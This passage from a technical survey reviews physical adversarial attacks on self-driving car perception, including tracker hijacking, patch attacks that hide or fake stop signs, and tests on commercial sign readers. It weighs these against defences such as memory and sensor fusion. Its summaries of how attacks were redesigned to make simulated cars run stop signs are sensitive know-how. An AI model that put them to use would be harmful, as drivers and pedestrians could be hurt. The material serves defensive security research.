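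Many benign disagreements are brief, so a check can wait to see whether a disagreement persists. For this reason, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) set out to distinguish passing faults from attacks in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*. If a check requires disagreement in five out of ten frames, a single raindrop won't trigger it. But at ten frames a second, it needs at least half a second to respond, and a car at 30 mph travels almost 7 metres in that time. Waiting also does little to filter out benign disagreements caused by a bus advertisement or a glass wall, which can last as long as the object is in view.

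### What a car should do after an alarm

The car has to respond to an alarm without knowing which sensor is wrong. It could act on any object that either sensor reports. This protects it against hiding attacks, because lidar points from a pedestrian hidden from the camera are enough to make it brake, but it also lets anyone with a suitable laser or poster stop the car. Acting only on objects that both sensors report would prevent most false stops but allow a single patch to hide a pedestrian.

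Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than slowing down needlessly. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should slow down whenever the chance that the pedestrian is real exceeds about 0.1%. The threshold for an emergency stop should be higher because, as Cao and colleagues note, the vehicle behind may not stop in time.

Slowing down also gives the check more time to gather evidence. Going from 30 mph to 15 mph cuts the stopping distance from about 13 metres to just over 3. As the car slows, its view of the object changes, more lidar beams hit the object, and a brief fault may clear. If the sensors still disagree when the distance to the object is close to the car's stopping distance, the car should stop, or hand over control before then if there is an attentive driver. The planner needs both sensors' reports, because it has no reason to slow down if it receives only a fused list that has already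 dropped the pedestrian.

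## Memory across frames in trackers and commercial sign readers

Ordinary driving software already tolerates brief disagreements between frames, although it wasn't designed to stop attackers. A tracker accepts an object only after several detections, then keeps it through several misses. Some commercial sign readers keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it. This memory doesn't flag attacks, but it determines which of a patch's errors reach the planner and how long they last.

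### Confirming and deleting a track

Two settings control a tracker's memory, as Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. The tracker confirms a new object after $H$ consecutive detections and deletes it after $R$ consecutive frames without a matching box. In between, a Kalman filter predicts where the object should be. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues use a published recommendation of $H=6$ and $R=60$, which works as follows:

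| What the detector does | What the tracker does |
|---|---|
| reports a false pedestrian for 5 frames | never confirms it |
| reports a false pedestrian for 6 frames | confirms it, then keeps it for up to 2 seconds after the last detection |
| misses a real van for 59 frames | keeps the van at its predicted position |
| misses a real van for 60 frames | deletes the van, then needs 6 detections to restore it |

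The tracker's rules filter out an error that lasts five frames, but an error that lasts six creates a false pedestrian track that persists for two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres.

Hiding a confirmed object is much harder with these settings, because a single detection restarts the count of misses. Whether an attack works therefore depends on its longest unbroken run of misses, rather than on the share of frames in which it succeeds, which Jia and colleagues conclude must be over 98%. A patch that fails in every sixtieth frame never gets the van deleted, even though it succeeds 98.3% of the time. Two unbroken seconds of misses during a ten-second approach are enough to get it deleted, although the patch then succeeds only 20% of the time.

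The requirement also depends on $R$, and real software often has a shorter memory. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list $H=4$ and $R=6$ for Apollo, and $H=3$ and $R=5$ for Autoware. If a patch has a 90% chance of hiding a van in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that the van is missed in six given consecutive frames is 53%. For 60 frames, the chance is 0.2%.

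### Hijacking a track

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's predictions. In what Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch makes the detector replace the correct box around a vehicle with a similar one slightly to one side. The shifted box still overlaps the predicted one, so the tracker matches it to the vehicle and estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways.

In an example with invented numbers, a van's box is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the picture, and the tracker accepts a new box if its overlap ratio with the prediction is at least 0.5. In frame 1, the patch shifts the box 30 pixels to the right. The overlap ratio is $70/130\approx0.54$, so the tracker accepts it. The filter moves its estimate halfway, by 15 pixels, and gives the van a speed of 15 pixels a frame. It then predicts a total shift of 30 pixels by frame 2 and 45 by frame 3.

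If the correct box returns in frame 2, it overlaps the prediction by 0.54, and the tracker recovers. If the patch hides the van in frame 2 and the correct box returns in frame 3, the overlap is only $55/145\approx0.38$, so the tracker treats the van as a new object while the old track keeps drifting right.

Jia and colleagues describe two uses for hijacking a track. A patch on a parked car can make the car seem to pull out, and the false track can last for $R$ frames, or two seconds. A patch on the car ahead can make it seem to leave the lane. Once the patch stops working, the real car stays missing for only $H$ frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres. To cause a collision this way, the attacker would probably have to keep hiding the car after the hijack.

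The team tested the attack digitally on 20 dashcam clips hand-picked from a random sample of 100. It needed two to three attacked frames on average. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections. With three frames, hijacking succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most about 25% of the time. The hiding attack worked in cases where the vehicle changed direction while hidden and no longer matched its predicted position.

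The figure of almost 100% applies only once the patch has produced the required false boxes, which proved difficult. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) retested the attack on several detectors and trackers, and it succeeded only about a quarter as often as their own attack, *ControlLoc*. They attribute this to the older attack trying to erase one box and create another at the same time. *ControlLoc* first searches for the best place on the vehicle for the patch, then optimises the pattern for it. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests. With a printed patch on the back of a real car, it succeeded in an average of 77.5% of tests across different backgrounds, light levels and directions. In simulations with Apollo, 81.3% of attacks caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop.

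The attacker needs to know the detector but not the tracker, because most trackers work in similar ways. *PapMOT* (2025) presents another physical patch attack on trackers, so far for pedestrian scenes.

A hijacked track should leave evidence that a consistency check could use. The old track loses its box, and an apparently new object appears where the old one was. An ordinary tracker starts another track without reporting the mismatch. A check could raise an alarm instead, but it would have to avoid false alarms when one vehicle passes behind another, which produces the same pattern.

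### Losing the track by changing the label

A misclassification attack can also erase a tracker's memory. Apollo and Autoware match boxes partly by label, so a new label can break the match even if the box hasn't moved. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, showed this on a nuScenes recording by switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle, and after half a second it deleted the car's track along with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction stage to use, so the system stopped predicting where the car would go.

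The researchers inserted the wrong label into the recording instead of using a patch to cause it, so this demonstrates a weakness in the tracker and not a complete attack. It does suggest that a wrong label can do more harm than just misidentifying an object. A car mistaken for a motorcycle is still an obstacle, but it is more dangerous if the system has no predicted path for it.

### When an error changes the driving

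Zhang and colleagues studied 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, and traced how each attack's errors would pass from one stage of a driving system to the next. To affect driving, an error has to last long enough to survive tracking, concern something near the vehicle's path, and occur in a situation where it matters. A missed stop sign is dangerous at a busy junction, while a wrong label on a distant parked car may change nothing. If the system fuses several sensors, the false reading must also outweigh the correct ones.

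Processing steps in the full software can stop an error that looks serious in a simplified test. Apollo smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and may skip the prediction if an object moves too slowly. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that Lou and colleagues' cardboard attack, which made a parked car seem about to move, would work on Apollo.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks that fool a detector also change how a car drives. They printed stop signs for five published combinations of attack and detector, then filmed them from the driver's position at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They calculated how often each detector found the sign in each distance range and reproduced those rates in a simulator, where a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car at 25 to 35 mph.

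None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign, although the most successful one hid it in 71.2% of frames. That average included long distances at which the detector often missed an ordinary sign too. A car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, and one attack left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker confirmed the sign before the car had to brake.

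The team then redesigned the attacks in two ways. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. At a constant speed $v$ and $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent width is

$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta Lf}{v s^2}$$

The redesigned attacks sample each size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$ instead of uniformly, which corrects the weakness that VisionGuard's developers had noticed. They also exclude distances too short for the car to stop in time, and concentrate on the range from the minimum stopping distance to the distance at which the detector first finds an ordinary sign.

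The table shows how often the car ran the sign in ten simulated drives per setting. RP₂ is the attack on detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, and FTE is a later attack.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (with a smoother pattern) |
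| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The attacks worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where a patch hides it more easily. A longer memory did not help much. At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE attack succeeded in about 98% of drives on average across three trackers, including one that keeps an object through 40 missed frames. A tracker can only keep a sign it has confirmed, and this attack hid the sign almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away.

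The simulation may have made the original attacks look weaker than they are because it dropped detections at random. A sign hidden in 65% of frames therefore had only about an 8% chance of staying hidden for six given frames in a row. In real video, detections in neighbouring frames tend to fail together, which produces longer gaps. The results also apply mainly to stop signs. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of simulated drives in its original form and in 82% after it was redesigned.

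### Tests on four commercial cars

Few researchers have tested patches on the software in production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial sign reader in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five possible models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't reveal which four they used.

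The team put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to hide them. They reproduced RP₂, FTE and SIB, three attacks that had previously transferred to unfamiliar detectors. They computed each pattern separately against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because they had no access to the cars' models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

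The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, RP₂ computed against Faster R-CNN and SIB computed against YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. FTE failed on every car, although its developers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial model.

Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that existing patches do not work on commercial cars in general. They don't show whether the cars would resist an attacker who had extracted their software and optimised a patch for it.

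### A sign reader that remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the cars' memory to find out why the attacks did so poorly. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. A tracker typically drops a hidden object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

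This makes hiding attacks harder, because the patch has to work at every moment when the car could memorise the sign. It makes creating attacks easier, because one success is enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate the chances as

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The car's approach to the sign has length $d$ and is divided into $n$ equal ranges. In range $i$, the attack succeeds in a share $f_i$ of frames. The car drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, so it gets $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time because it must work at every chance, while a creating attack succeeds 97% of the time because it needs to work only once.

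Like VisionGuard's theorem, these formulas assume that the patch's success in one frame is independent of its success in others. If the patch instead works either throughout the approach or not at all, both kinds of attack succeed 50% of the time. The real difference in their success rates is probably between zero and the difference the formulas give.

Applying the formula for hiding to measurements from real printed signs reduced the success rate of RP₂ from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%, even when the attacker knew the detector. On the same basis, SIB's creating attack had a success rate of 87.6%. Against detectors the attacker did not know, SIB's success rates were 64.2% for creating and 12.4% for hiding.

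Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on commercial cars. The car that forgot signs still resisted all six patterns on its stop sign, and the car that was fooled had a memory. Many of the patterns may not have transferred to the cars' models. The slow test speed also favoured the cars. Over a 30-metre approach with $t$ at one second, a car has about 13 chances to memorise a sign at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. A patch that blocks each chance with 90% probability would hide the sign from the slower car in 24% of drives and from the faster one in 79%.

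Creating attacks have worked much better than hiding attacks on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that a sign reader takes for a traffic sign. DiffSign succeeded in 97% of tests on cars from two leading brands, using two types of sign in different positions. In a separate simulation of a whole driving system, the patterns always caused an unnecessary emergency stop. The gap between 97% and the 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the theory about memory, but DiffSign is also a newer method, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of memory.

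Memory also changes what a defence has to achieve. A defence against a hiding attack only has to restore the sign long enough for the car to memorise it, while a defence against a creating attack has to block the false sign every time. Requiring more detections before memorising a sign would make false signs harder to create but real ones easier to hide. When a patch makes the car misclassify a sign, the result depends on whether a later label replaces the first. If it doesn't, a patch that works only from far away can leave the wrong speed limit in memory even after the car sees the sign clearly.

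### Which sensors deployed cars carry

Additional sensors probably had little effect on these sign tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States document a windscreen camera for reading signs, and found no mention of any other source for 12 of them. A map could help check a permanent sign, but no map would have included the temporary signs on the car park roof.

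Makers disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs for driving as a whole. Weißenberg (2026) reports in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other makers combine several types of sensor. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes Tesla's omission of lidar and radar as intentional. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that camera-only systems reach their limits well before they are safe enough to drive without anyone at the wheel. According to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, on the French site Developpez.com, Waymo uses cameras for detailed colour images, lidar for a 3D map of the surroundings and radar to measure speed directly.

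Both designs are in use or nearing production. By early September 2026, Waymo was operating about 4,000 robotaxis in 14 American cities and providing about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to 中财网 (2026), in *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠*. Tesla was preparing to mass-produce the Cybercab, a camera-only car with no steering wheel or pedals. Rivian is among the makers still adding lidar. Castillo (2026), in *Rivian Doesn't Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, expects the first lidar-equipped Rivian R2 to reach customers in 2027, but argues that cameras have improved enough for Rivian to drop the plan.

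A list of a car's sensors doesn't show whether the car would notice a patch. A car can fuse its sensors without checking them against each other, and a camera-only car can still compare detections across cameras or frames. Black-box road tests can't show this either, since an attack may fail simply because the pattern didn't transfer to the car's model.

### Redundancy against faults and against attackers

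Makers add sensors largely because each type fails in different conditions. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. A patch that always hides the pedestrian from the camera raises that to once in 1,000, even if the lidar works normally. An object like the dented cone, which fools both sensors, removes the benefit of having a second one.

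Ordinary driving provides good evidence about the first of these cases and very little about the other two. Waymo bases its argument for using several sensors on more than 200 million miles of driving, but probably hardly any of those miles included a patch optimised against its models. Research on attacks has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only four had been tested against sensor fusion.

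Tests for faults can also be too mild. Studies of poorly synchronised sensors typically assume delays of under half a second, but some attacks can slow a detector by more than eight seconds. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

Redundancy designed with an attacker in mind can use different sensors rather than copies of the same one. Sound at the right frequency can disturb the motion sensors that keep a drone stable, and three identical sensors would all respond to the same sound. Zhang and colleagues note that flight controllers such as Pixhawk therefore combine motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies.
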